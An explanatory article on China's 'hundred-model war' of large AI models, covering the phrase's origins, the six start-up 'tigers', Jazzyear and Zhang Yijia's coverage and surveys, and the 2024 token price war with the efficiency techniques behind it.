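# Zhang Yijia and Jazzyear on China's "hundred-model war"

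## Jazzyear, Zhang Yijia and the contest they covered

The "hundred-model war" (百模大战) is the Chinese press's name for the rush by Chinese companies and institutes to release large AI models, which began in 2023 in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Price cuts followed in 2024, and then a shakeout among the companies. Jazzyear (甲子光年, also rendered Jiazi Guangnian or Jiazi Light Year), a Beijing technology publication and research house, was one of the outlets that covered the contest. Zhang Yijia (张一甲) founded and runs Jazzyear.

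### What the companies were building and selling

A large model (大模型) is a large neural network trained on broad data. In Chinese usage the term most often means a language model. A foundation model is a general-purpose large model that can serve as the base for many products. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese terms, adds that developers can fine-tune such a model, meaning that they train it a little further for a particular task. They can thus turn one foundation model into a hospital assistant, a tutoring program and a tool for bank clerks.

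Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. According to the technology news site TechNode, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, said that training the company's Yi-Lightning model took a month and a half on 2,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and cost about 2% of what Elon Musk's company xAI had spent. The comparison is a founder's own and includes no sum of money, but it shows that a start-up could enter the contest with far less than the American leaders were spending.

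Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. A developer pays for pre-training once per model, but inference uses computing power for every request, so a popular model can be expensive to keep available. Use of the Doubao model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, grew more than 33-fold in the seven months to mid-December 2024, according to *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, a cover story in the magazine Caixin Weekly (Liu, 2025). ByteDance's inference bill would have grown in proportion unless each answer became cheaper to produce.

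Developers count and bill this use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's GPT-4-32k could take in about 32,000 tokens at a time, or around 25,000 words according to TechNode, so a token of English is roughly four-fifths of a word. Business customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software call the model, and pay by the token. Developers cut this price per token in 2024.

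Some developers also give the model away by releasing open weights, the trained model parameters, for others to download and run. The Beijing start-up Moonshot did this with Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Shenzhen Government Online, other developers could then use, adapt and extend the model without training one from scratch. They still had to pay for computing, but they no longer had to buy tokens from Moonshot. Chinese sources generally call such models "open source", a looser term, since a company can publish the weights without its training data. The label may also come before the release, as when Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* announced Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 while the full weights were still to come.

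### Where the phrase came from

Colville found one of the earliest printed uses of "hundred-model war" in March 2023, on a specialist podcast called OneMoreAI. An unnamed Chinese AI entrepreneur said that everyone agreed China needed a big model of its own, and that the stage just beginning would end with a few strong models. Developers therefore used the phrase from the start to predict that many would enter the field, because ChatGPT had shown that such a model could be built and regulators were leaving newcomers alone, and that competition would remove most of them.

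State media adopted the phrase the same year, in a more positive tone. Xinhua, the official news agency, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it as shorthand for the many Chinese companies competing for talent, users and clients. The phrase made the state broadcaster's list of the top ten buzzwords of 2023, which Xinhua and a government think tank compiled. In October 2023 the *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the *People's Daily*, argued that hundreds of models were key to building the country's AI infrastructure and spreading AI through its industries.

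The phrase "hundred-model war" echoes the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战) of 1940, in which Communist forces under Peng Dehuai attacked the invading Japanese. Later accounts made the campaign a legend of courage and sacrifice. The two Chinese names differ by one character, with "model" replacing "regiment". Colville says only that the phrase calls up the offensive "for some", and does not identify anyone who coined it with the battle in mind, so it is safer to treat the echo as part of the phrase's appeal than as its origin.

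In July 2024 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the hundred-model war had wasted a great deal of resources, especially computing power, and that China had too many models with too few practical uses. Baidu sold its own model and stood to gain if rivals gave up, so his remark should be treated with some caution. But Colville, writing from outside the industry, similarly says that many of the models resembled one another and ChatGPT, and that some companies launched one mainly to avoid looking inactive. The same entry describes the contest both as a product of loose oversight and as a battle that the state carefully coordinated. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless perhaps the government encouraged companies to enter and left the rest to them.

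### How many models there were

"Hundred" was a figure of speech, and the actual count soon passed it. Chinese developers had released over 300 large models by the end of 2023, according to TechNode. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (28 July 2025) reported that China had about 40% of the world's 3,755 large models. The count came from a Xinhua report citing that year's World AI Conference.

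Set side by side, the two figures suggest that the total grew fivefold in nineteen months. That only follows if the people who compiled them counted the same things, and neither article says what it counts as a model. There are several reasons to think that the totals take in a great deal more than rivals to ChatGPT:

- Specialised models count too. TechNode speaks of general-purpose and specialised models together, and Xinmin Weekly (2025) divides the field's products into general models, models for a single industry, and models small enough to run on a phone or other device.
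- One company can add many entries. The start-up Baichuan released two models of different sizes within 100 days of its founding, and another, StepFun, launched 11 in ten months.
- The 2025 figure covers every model released "to date". A model that its developer has since abandoned would still be in it.

Colville, writing in mid-2024, also puts the total at over 300, but adds that government statisticians reported in March 2024 that only about 100 of the models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. By that test, the name "hundred-model war" was roughly accurate. Even fewer companies could train a leading foundation model, and most forecasts about survival concerned perhaps a dozen companies.

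### The companies

Xinmin Weekly sorts the builders that remained at the end of 2024 into three groups. These are internet giants, new start-ups, and older AI companies such as SenseTime, which made its name in computer vision. The start-ups drew the most speculation, and six of them became known as the six tigers (六小虎, literally "six little tigers"). Investors valued each of the six at over $1 billion by the end of 2024. Liu reports that the valuations of four of them, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot, had passed 20 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion).

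| Company | Began | Founder | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (智谱) | June 2019 | Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University | Releasing its own pre-trained language model in August 2022, before ChatGPT |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | The companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI |
| Baichuan (百川智能) | March 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou | Models for health care, education and finance |
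| Moonshot (月之暗面) | March or April 2023 | Yang Zhilin | The chatbot Kimi, which could read very long texts |
| StepFun (阶跃星辰) | April 2023 | Jiang Daxin, formerly a vice president at Microsoft | Models that handle images, video and speech as well as text |
| 01.AI (零一万物) | March or July 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Apple, Microsoft and Google | Training at low cost |

Moonshot and 01.AI each have two dates because the sources disagree. TechNode gives the earlier date for Moonshot and the later one for 01.AI, and Liu gives the reverse. The difference matters little, but the dates do show that four of the six companies were less than two years old when the press began to call them leaders.

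The incumbents, the established technology companies that build large models, could fund the work from their older businesses. Baidu runs China's main search engine. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance makes Doubao, whose app was the most used of its kind in China by November 2024, according to Liu. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat. By January 2026 it had hired the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu as its principal AI researcher, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

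Some incumbents had also invested in the start-ups they competed with. According to the funding rounds that TechNode lists, Alibaba or its cloud arm had put money into at least four of the six tigers (Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI), and Tencent into at least two. An incumbent could therefore lose customers to a start-up and still gain as its shareholder.

DeepSeek was a serious contender to win the contest, but it was not one of the six tigers. Liu describes it separately, as an affiliate of a quantitative investment firm, and notes that it had just released an open model, DeepSeek-V3, which it claimed was close to OpenAI's GPT-4o in ability. The tigers' name was associated with high valuations from outside investors, so it was a better guide to where venture capital had gone than to who had the best model.

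### Jazzyear's business and Zhang's place in it

Jazzyear calls itself a think tank on China's technology industry in *张一甲：2026年人工智能趋势判断* (2026), the text of a talk by Zhang that the company posted on the web portal NetEase (网易). It also publishes journalism, and its research arm writes reports on particular markets. It holds conferences under the name Jiazi Gravity (甲子引力), including a year-end gathering and a separate meeting on technology investment, and issues lists of leading companies and investors.

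The most recent year-end conference took place in Beijing on 1 December 2026. Jazzyear claims more than 2,000 attendees, over 120 speakers and an online audience above 20,000 in its own account, 网易's *2000余人次到场、120余位嘉宾共话AI“第二序章”，「2026甲子引力年终盛典」圆满落幕* (2026). Zhang, the founder and chief executive, opened the day with an annual report containing 20 judgements about the AI industry. Researchers, founders and investors spoke after her, and Jazzyear then announced the "Jiazi 100", its list of Chinese technology companies, and a list of technology investors.

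The companies that Jazzyear covers also send speakers to its events and appear on its lists. This gives its writers unusual access to founders, but also gives Jazzyear a reason to stay on good terms with people whose prospects it assesses. Readers may want to bear that in mind when its coverage is favourable, though it does not show that any given judgement is wrong. That can be checked by comparing the judgement with what later happened.

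Such a comparison depends on knowing who made the judgement, because "Jazzyear said" can refer to different people's words. In some of what Jazzyear publishes, Zhang speaks for herself. In the August 2026 talk, for example, she put general-purpose large models among the fields where technical barriers are high and investors want quick results. The December account reports that she compared present-day AI to a newborn child, but a member of staff wrote the summary, so the idea is Zhang's but the exact wording may not be.

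Jazzyear's staff also publish their own analysis. 买合木提 (2024) surveyed China's open-source large models, investment in them and their commercial uses in *2024人工智能开源大模型生态研究*. The report's credits list the author and Song Tao, who guided the research, but not Zhang. She is responsible for the report as its publisher because she runs the company that issued it, but she may not have agreed with every line.

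Jazzyear also publishes the views of people it interviews or invites to speak at its conferences. It runs the conference talks and panel discussions at length under its own name. When a founder on one of those panels predicts that most model companies will fail, that is the founder's opinion, usually about competitors, and Jazzyear vouches only that the founder said it. The entrepreneur's forecast of a few survivors, made on the OneMoreAI podcast, is a similar case from outside Jazzyear. Colville's dictionary entry records the forecast, but it is still the entrepreneur's.

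## How Jazzyear and Zhang described the surge

Jazzyear's fullest account of the surge is a survey of AI practitioners who took part in it, which its reporters Liu, Suhoi and Zhao published in February 2024. Zhang gave her own explanations in retrospect, in talks and annual reports from 2025 and 2026.

### Why so many models appeared at once

Chinese developers were building large models before ChatGPT. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for AI in 2017, and Colville notes that model releases rose sharply in both China and the US in 2021. A report presented at a Beijing forum in May 2023 listed 79 models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some of these predated ChatGPT, according to *中国大模型简史03*, a history of the field that the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) carried in September 2026.

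ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made the work urgent. The chatbot passed 100 million monthly users within two months, and technology giants, start-ups and research institutes then rushed into the field, as 赵 and 刘 (2023) reported for the *Global Times* in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后*. The speech-technology company iFlytek began its large-model programme on 15 December, fifteen days after the release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 with pre-recorded videos instead of a live demonstration, and Robin Li admitted on stage that the company was not fully ready. Between 9 and 11 April, four more companies (360, SenseTime, Kunlun and Alibaba) announced models or opened them for testing. When Wang Xiaochuan introduced Baichuan on 10 April, he began his open letter by counting the 131 days since ChatGPT's release.

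Developers also learned from ChatGPT what their own models lacked. Zeng Guoyang, chief technology officer of the start-up ModelBest (面壁智能), told Jazzyear that his team had thought it was at least a year behind and had no idea how OpenAI had trained the chatbot. In February 2023 Zeng paid out of his own pocket to label 260 sample dialogues, trained a model on them, and found that it behaved much like ChatGPT. That is too few dialogues to train a language model from scratch, so the result must have depended on earlier pre-training. A team that already had a pre-trained model was closer to a working chatbot than it knew, which helps to explain how so many chatbots could appear within months.

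Investors were willing to fund the work, at least when they knew the founder. In March 2023, Kai-Fu Lee announced that money and computing power were arriving for the company later named 01.AI. Baichuan started with $50 million, which 钛媒体 attributes to Wang and his friends. 买合木提, in Jazzyear's June 2024 report on open-source models, instead lists a $50 million round from Tencent, Xiaomi and others. By that report's figures, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and Zhipu had together raised about $2.9 billion by mid-June 2024, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's total.

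Investors were enthusiastic too. According to Jiemian's *Is the age of Large Language Models just arrived*, shares in Kunlun, a games company, had risen by more than 80% since March, when it was preparing to test its model, although the company had said that its AI products earned nothing.

Zhang said in the August 2026 talk carried by 网易 that in fields such as general-purpose large models, the concept tends to attract attention before there is much of a business, and money and talent gather quickly. She said a company that does not enter fast never gets to compete. Investors then want milestones, and the valuation of a company that cannot keep producing them may collapse.

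She was describing the market of 2026, but the mechanism fits the spring of 2023 well. A launch event was a milestone a company could reach quickly, so impatient investors probably encouraged launches of unfinished products. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in May 2023 that venture investors would want to know when research would become a product. He instead had money, chips and staff from his investment firm, High-Flyer, and put off designing applications.

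Open weights lowered the cost of entry further. On 14 March 2023 Zhipu and Tsinghua University released ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6.2 billion parameters that needed about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory. Within a couple of weeks a compressed version needed only about 6 gigabytes, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. The first licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Zhipu opened the model to registered businesses in July, the same month Meta released Llama 2. On the day Baichuan published a model in June, outside developers were already discussing how to fine-tune it on a consumer graphics card.

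The saving was large. 买合木提 puts the cost of training Meta's first Llama model at up to $10 million, and cites a Huawei figure of $12 million for developing and training one large model. In the same report, 买合木提 argues that such sums shut out smaller companies and institutes, but also counts 254 Chinese organisations with models of at least a billion parameters. Both can be true if many of the 254 built on other developers' work. Of the 122 in Beijing, 85 made models for particular industries and 37 made general-purpose ones.

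Open weights probably explain the later, specialised part of the surge better than its beginning. The companies that launched in early April 2023 had less than a month to work with ChatGLM-6B, so most of them must have started before its release.

Regulation restricted some companies, although light regulation is often added to these causes. Yi Bo, founder of the software company YiChuang, told Jazzyear that platforms removed his company's data analysis chatbot in April 2023 because the rules were unclear, and that the company then gave up on consumer products in China. Companies were free to announce models months before they could offer them to the general public, and several of the better-known chatbots stayed in limited testing until the end of August.

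### The February 2024 survey

Liu and colleagues said they had invited more than 30 practitioners, and the published article has answers from 33. Eight worked on foundation models, eight on the software and computing beneath them, eight on generating images, video and 3D objects, and eight on products for particular industries. The last was an academic researcher. Jazzyear put five questions to them:

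- What is your keyword for 2023?
- What was your "magic moment", the one that impressed you most?
- Did you ever feel lost amid the technological shocks, and what changed that?
- What important event might happen in AI in 2024?
- What would you tell yourself a year ago, and what would you ask yourself a year from now?

Many of the keywords were about speed or strain, including "running", "acceleration", "fast forward", "roller coaster" and "anxiety". Tu Cunchao, chief executive of MiLu Intelligence, chose "walking a tightrope". His company had been short of money all year, and his magic moment was a text message the night before payday saying that an investment had arrived.

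The most useful answers come from people who explained why they did or did not build a foundation model. Liu Yongsheng, who runs Hyperparameter Technology, said his team agonised over pre-training in the first half of 2023. It then watched better-resourced Chinese teams release models still far behind ChatGPT, and asked why it should do any better. He concluded that the team had underestimated the difficulty and overestimated its ability to stand out. Han Qing of the data company Kyligence had decided at the start of the year that building large models was "not our game". He expected the technology to get cheaper and planned to use it in Kyligence's products.

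Li Bojie, co-founder of LogenicAI, at first thought foundation models were the most valuable direction in AI, but then concluded that the world "does not need many" of them and felt rather lost. Open models fine-tuned for a particular field outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at less than a tenth of the cost, and he doubted that he could build anything better at the same size. He therefore chose to work on the software between models and applications. His reasoning shows that open weights made it cheaper to release a model but harder to justify pre-training one.

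Li Zhifei, founder of the voice-technology company Mobvoi, had kept building. One night in April 2023, his model, Sequence Monkey, impressed him so much that he talked to it until two in the morning. But he said he would tell his earlier self to spend more time finding the "soul" of his models and products. During the battle of hundreds of models, he said, many practitioners were busy and panicked every day but lacked a "soul". By this he meant answers to practical questions, such as what a company wants to make, what will stop others from copying it, how it will earn money, and what it will contribute that others do not.

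Other evidence supports his complaint. Chen Hongyang, who led the large-model team at the research institute Zhejiang Lab, told Jazzyear that the team had worried about models becoming alike and practical uses being neglected. 林 (2023) had made both criticisms in June 2023 in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, writing that Chinese language models had reached the stage of launch events but not commercial use. A month later, more than 30 teams showed models at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One reporter said afterward that models were everywhere but it was hard to name an application that had made a deep impression.

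The forecasts are harder to judge. Guo Rentong, a partner at the database company Zilliz, predicted that large models would fail to break through in reasoning and planning, that this would narrow their practical uses, and that investment enthusiasm might fall worldwide. In August 2026 Zhang recalled that her firm had summed up the previous year's market as one that had stopped falling, which implies an earlier decline. But she was speaking of Chinese private investment as a whole, so her remark is weak evidence about AI and no evidence about the rest of the world. Guo's reason for expecting a fall has not held up. By December 2026 Zhang was pointing to AI's progress on open mathematical problems, including recent proof work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Jazzyear's account on 网易.

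Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, called 2024 "the first year of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work). He expected technology, products and social impact all to reach a new level. He gave no threshold that would prove the prediction wrong, and his company sold the technology. Another survey respondent, Li Guanghua, co-founder of the translation company LanguageX, was less confident. He expected the intelligence of foundation models to peak in 2024 and GPT-5 to disappoint. He was wrong about the peak, as foundation models have kept improving since then.

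Jazzyear did not say how it chose its 33 insiders, and it let many of them promote their products. Zhipu is the only one of the six tigers represented, so the survey largely misses the start-ups that raised the most money. The insiders were also explaining their decisions after the fact, when they could easily present a decision not to pre-train as foresight. The answers cannot show how common any motive was and are weak evidence about the future. They are better evidence of how the decisions felt to the people making them. Admissions such as Liu Yongsheng's and Li Zhifei's deserve particular weight, because neither man had an obvious reason to invent them.

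### Did the contest waste computing power?

In July 2024 Robin Li complained that the hundred-model war had wasted computing power, but granted that foundation models had helped China catch up with the leading edge of AI. Baidu had already questioned the need for so many models in June 2023, when Hou Zhenyu, a vice president of the company, said that not every business needed its own large model and advised businesses to act within their means. That same month ByteDance's cloud arm opened a platform where businesses could rent models from Baichuan, MiniMax, Zhipu and others.

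The charge is more serious because computing power was scarce, and chips used to train lookalike models were unavailable for other work. 买合木提 cites government figures that put the US share of the world's AI computing power in 2022 at 45% and China's at 28%, and notes that Washington had barred sales of the A100, a leading Nvidia chip, to China.

Li did not estimate the waste, but the Jazzyear report's figures allow a rough calculation. The first Llama model took about 2,000 A100s for 21 days, so a hundred training runs of that size would need 4.2 million chip-days, or 10,000 chips working for about fourteen months. High-Flyer, a single investment firm, had about 10,000 computing cards, according to Liang. A hundred final training runs would therefore have used a substantial amount of computing power, but hardly a crippling amount for a country of China's size. The actual total would be higher,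 since developers also run failed experiments and train new versions. You Yang, founder of the AI software company Luchen, recalled in the survey that many companies began 2023 by announcing models of more than 100 billion parameters, but that smaller, more capable models were challenging them by the end of the year.

The contest did give many people experience with a new technology. Zeng said that ModelBest grew from fewer than ten people to hundreds during the surge, and that he no longer had to explain to friends what a large model was. iFlytek reported 178,000 new large-model developers on its platform between May and October 2023. 买合木提 describes a shortage of more than five million AI workers in China, so this experience was presumably valuable even when the model was not. Companies that never pre-trained a model also gained, because they could adapt weights that rivals were giving away.

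The technology has spread since. In *大模型的牌桌正在收敛，投资人的钱还在往哪儿涌？*, 吕 and 刘 (2026) report that daily use of large models in China reached 450 trillion tokens by July 2026, a 3,000-fold rise in two and a half years, and that the share of US companies building AI applications on Chinese models rose from 4.5% to 46% in a year. Not all of this can be credited to the many developers of 2023. The same article describes foundation models as a field with few entrants, and a handful of developers could have produced much of the same growth. DeepSeek, for example, filled many of its core technical posts with recent graduates and borrowed staff from High-Flyer. Li was probably right that there were too many similar models, but the experience people gained makes "waste" too strong a word for the whole effort.

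### Zhang's stages and the "second prologue"

Zhang has divided these years into stages: surprise in 2023, "commercial interrogation" in 2024, and in 2025 Default AI, her name for AI that comes switched on without the user choosing it. The survey supports her account of the surprise, but the commercial questions started earlier than her stages suggest, since Liang was asking them in May 2023 and 林 in June. The stages work best as a guide to what preoccupied the industry each year. In her 2025 report, she also raised social and security worries, which had been almost absent from the survey. Li Guanghua was the only respondent to mention AI safety as such, and he said he had worried about it more when he overestimated the models.

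By August 2026 Zhang thought investors were pressing harder for results. She listed general-purpose large models among the fields moving from "waiting for the future" to showing a return. Investment in Chinese private companies had risen by 91.6% in the first half of the year but the number of deals by only 15.6%, so the average deal was about two-thirds larger. Zhang concluded that money had returned but was going mainly to safer bets. In 2023, by contrast, investment had helped many newcomers enter the field.

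In October Jazzyear marked its ninth anniversary with an essay titled "AI has only just entered its 'second prologue' and is far from its second half" (网易, *AI刚刚进入“第二序章”，远未到下半场*, 2026). Zhang developed the idea in her annual report on 1 December. According to Jazzyear's summary on 网易, intelligence emerged in the first prologue and will grow in the second, and AI is moving from a "finite game" of solving set tasks to an "infinite game" that includes science, engineering, business and society.

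Li Zhifei had already spoken of a "second half" in February 2024, but he meant the competition among companies, while Zhang meant the technology. Her claim is therefore compatible with a shakeout, since AI could have most of its development ahead of it even if most of the companies that built models in 2023 drop out. The claim also suits a business that sells research and conferences about AI, though the year's advances in mathematics, which Zhang cited, give it some support.

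In 2023, developers concentrated on adding parameters, data and computing power for pre-training. In the December report, Zhang still regards such scaling as the main source of progress, but says it now also includes training after the first stage, computation while a model is answering, and the software that connects a model to its tools. She adds that a small model with specialist knowledge and tools can give a good return on some professional tasks. This is encouraging for the many developers who built models for a single industry, provided customers will pay for that knowledge and those tools.

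## The 2024 price war

Until the spring of 2024, leading Chinese models were expensive to use. Baidu charged 120 yuan (about $16.50) per million output tokens for Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA, which translates articles from the Chinese technology site 36Kr. On 6 May DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within about two weeks, most of the incumbents had cut their prices.

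### The cuts of May 2024

Developers charge separately for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes) because the two use different amounts of computing power. *大模型为何纷纷降价* (吴 and 崔, 2024) gives DeepSeek-V2's input price as 1 yuan per million tokens. The table shows the input price through the rest of the month.

| Date | Company and model | Yuan per million input tokens |
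|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 1 (previously 5) |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.5 (previously 20) |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | Free |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark | 21 |

ByteDance said the price of its Doubao model was 99% below the industry average for business customers, as Lim (2024) reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*. The size of the discount depends heavily on which model Doubao is compared with. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) gets a similar figure, 99.3%, by comparing Doubao with an Alibaba model that cost 120 yuan per million tokens. But Doubao was only 20% cheaper than DeepSeek-V2, which had been on sale for nine days.

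Alibaba made the most dramatic cut. On 21 May, it lowered the price of a billion input tokens on Qwen-Long from 20,000 yuan to 500 yuan. The same input would have cost 800 yuan with Doubao Pro and 1,000 yuan with DeepSeek-V2. Alibaba executive Liu Weiguang said that one yuan now bought two million tokens, or as much text as five copies of the Xinhua Dictionary.

Baidu responded within hours by making two models free, but both were lighter versions of Ernie, according to *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024). Tencent also made its lightest model free. It cut the input price of the stronger Hunyuan-Standard by almost 88% and the output price by 50%, according to *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024). iFlytek's reduced price was still more than 40 times that of Qwen-Long.

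Alibaba cut prices again in September. On 31 December it took 85% off Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images. This was Alibaba's third round of price cuts that year, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025).

### Why inference became cheaper

Part of the explanation is technical. When a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it does not have to recalculate them. This store is called the KV cache, after the two kinds of result, "keys" and "values". It grows with the length of the text, and each request needs its own cache.

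The cache affects the price because it takes up memory on the chip. A chip can load the model's parameters once and use them for many requests at the same time, which spreads the cost of loading them. If each request has a large cache, fewer requests fit in memory and each accounts for more of that cost.

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values in compressed form. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that earlier methods, which saved memory by sharing keys and values within the model, performed worse than the standard design. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) lists the later DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same method as V2, at 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 192 to 328 for the models it is compared against. For a text of 32,000 tokens, that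 is about 2.2 gigabytes instead of 6 to 10. The paper's own tests could not show the resulting gain in speed because of problems with the software for compressed caches, so a smaller cache does not necessarily make a service cheaper.

DeepSeek's other main saving comes from a design called "mixture of experts". This design divides part of the model into many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-R1, a later model, uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters. A developer can therefore build a very large model without paying to run all of it for every token.

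These methods help to explain how DeepSeek could charge so little without necessarily losing money. KrASIA reported that at peak use High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, could earn up to $35.40 an hour from each server and make a gross margin of more than 70%. The usual margin was presumably lower. In March 2025 Zhang Tong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said more generally that low prices do not have to mean losses, as Li (2025) reported in *LLM price war may lead to 'catfish effect'*.

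Prices were falling outside China too. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, attributed the year's crash in model prices to competition and greater efficiency. Efficiency alone explains the Chinese cuts poorly, since Alibaba's costs are unlikely to have fallen by 97% in the week after ByteDance announced its price.

### What the incumbents stood to gain

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also sell cloud computing, and KrASIA describes their large models as a "storefront" for it. In the example above, Alibaba gives up 19,500 yuan a month in token revenue. It can recover the money if the customer also moves its databases, storage and other computing to Alibaba's cloud and those services are profitable enough.

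The cloud companies had reason to try this in 2024. Growth in China's market for business cloud services slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second, according to Caixin Global (2024). Over the same months, the state-owned China Telecom overtook Tencent to become the third-largest seller of basic cloud infrastructure. Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD were already undercutting one another's cloud prices, Lim reports, so discounts on models extended a familiar tactic.

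Low prices could also bring in users and data. In *人工智能大模型"价格战"的原因及影响分析*, 王菲 and 王宇霞 (2024), researchers at the government-affiliated think tank CCID, named both as reasons for the price cuts, along with falling costs. They thought the internet companies hoped to repeat a strategy that had worked for them before, winning the market first and making money later. Users could change their habits quickly at this stage. Doubao had already overtaken Baidu's Ernie Bot in monthly users on Apple devices, although Baidu had entered the market first.

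### The start-ups' responses

A start-up that sold only access to its model had no cloud revenue to make up for a price cut. It could match Alibaba and lose the same 19,500 yuan a month on the customer in the example, or keep its price and try to persuade the customer that its model was worth 40 times as much as Qwen-Long. 王菲 and 王宇霞 expected the cuts to leave start-ups with less room to survive. Le also reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* that the discounts were putting pressure on start-ups.

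Among the six tigers, Zhipu cut its prices early, four days before ByteDance announced its price. Baichuan, Moonshot and 01.AI had not joined the price war by early July, according to *从技术路径，纵观国产大模型逆袭之路* (陈 and 王, 2024), a report for the broker Tebon Securities. Kai-Fu Lee said on 21 May that 01.AI would stay out and keep charging 20 yuan per million tokens for its latest model, Yi-Large. Qwen-Long had cost the same until that day.

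In public, start-up executives were generally positive about the price war. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports that executives from leading start-ups said at a conference in Beijing in June that it would speed up the release of more advanced models and help China close the gap with the US. One chief executive said that the company did not enter price wars without a strategy and put improving its products first (*CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market*, Global Times, 2024). The executives were speaking publicly and still needed customers and investors, so their remarks are weak evidence of how worried they were.

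DeepSeek complicates the argument about exposure because it started the price war without a cloud business like Alibaba's. But it had a wealthy parent, its own chips and an unusually efficient model. The start-ups most at risk were therefore those with neither low costs nor another source of money.

### The effect on businesses

In August 2024, Gartner's *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* found that several developers had cut the cost of inference through their APIs by more than 90%. Gartner's analysts expected the cuts to have very little short-term effect on businesses because companies had limited choice in how to deploy the models, the technology was at an early stage of adoption, and existing cost structures were hard to change.

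A bank that runs a model on its own servers saves nothing when Alibaba reduces its API price. Even a company that uses the API must pay people to build the application and check its answers. Gartner advised its clients to find a suitable use before considering moving the work to the cloud, but expected companies to move gradually from their own machines to the cloud as prices continued to fall, which was what the cloud companies wanted.

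A limited search found no text from 2024 in which Jazzyear or Zhang discussed the price cuts. However, Jazzyear had published a forecast about costs three months before the cuts began.

### Li Bojie's forecast

In Jazzyear's February 2024 survey, Li Bojie of LogenicAI said that seeing OpenAI's bill had convinced him that cost was the biggest barrier to consumer applications. He predicted that in 2024 the cost of inference on open models as good as GPT-3.5 would fall to 1% of the price of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 API, so developers could add large models to their applications without worrying about the expense. He already put the cost of specialised open models at less than a tenth of GPT-3.5's, so he was expecting roughly another tenfold fall.

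OpenAI charged about $0.50 per million input tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2024, so Li's target of 1% was half a cent. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for DeepSeek-V2, which had open weights. That is 28% of OpenAI's price. However, Li was forecasting cost, and a price includes profit. If DeepSeek really made a gross margin of 70%, its cost was about 4 cents, or 8% of OpenAI's price, which is still well above 1%.

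DeepSeek-V2 is a demanding test, because it had 236 billion parameters and a developer could probably match GPT-3.5 with a much smaller model. In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3 Mini, which had only 3.8 billion parameters. According to KrASIA, Microsoft claimed that it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 and ran smoothly on an iPhone chip. A developer whose application runs a model on the customer's own phone pays nothing per token. Baidu's free models are not evidence for the forecast, since a company can give away a service that is expensive to run.

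Li was right about the direction but probably too optimistic about the number, at least for models that developers reached through an API. His practical conclusion has held up better, because at 500 yuan for a billion input tokens, the cost of reading text no longer had to stop many developers from building something.

DeepSeek's later prices did not move closer to the 1% figure. In early August 2026, its V4-Flash model cost $0.28 per million output tokens, about the same as DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Customers were getting a far better model for that price, an improvement that price per token does not measure.

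### Zhang's judgement and the prices of 2026

In her 2025 report, Zhang judged that competition had shifted to the cost per unit of intelligence. Prices in 2026 are a good test of that judgment, because developers both raised and cut them sharply that year.

According to 钟 (2026), in *大模型Token定价权之争白热化*, the average Chinese output price rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Such an average can rise just because developers launch more expensive models, but some companies also charged more for existing services. Zhipu, which had been quick to cut prices in 2024, raised its API prices by a total of 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and Zhang Peng said use still grew about fourfold. Tencent raised one of its charges by 463%.

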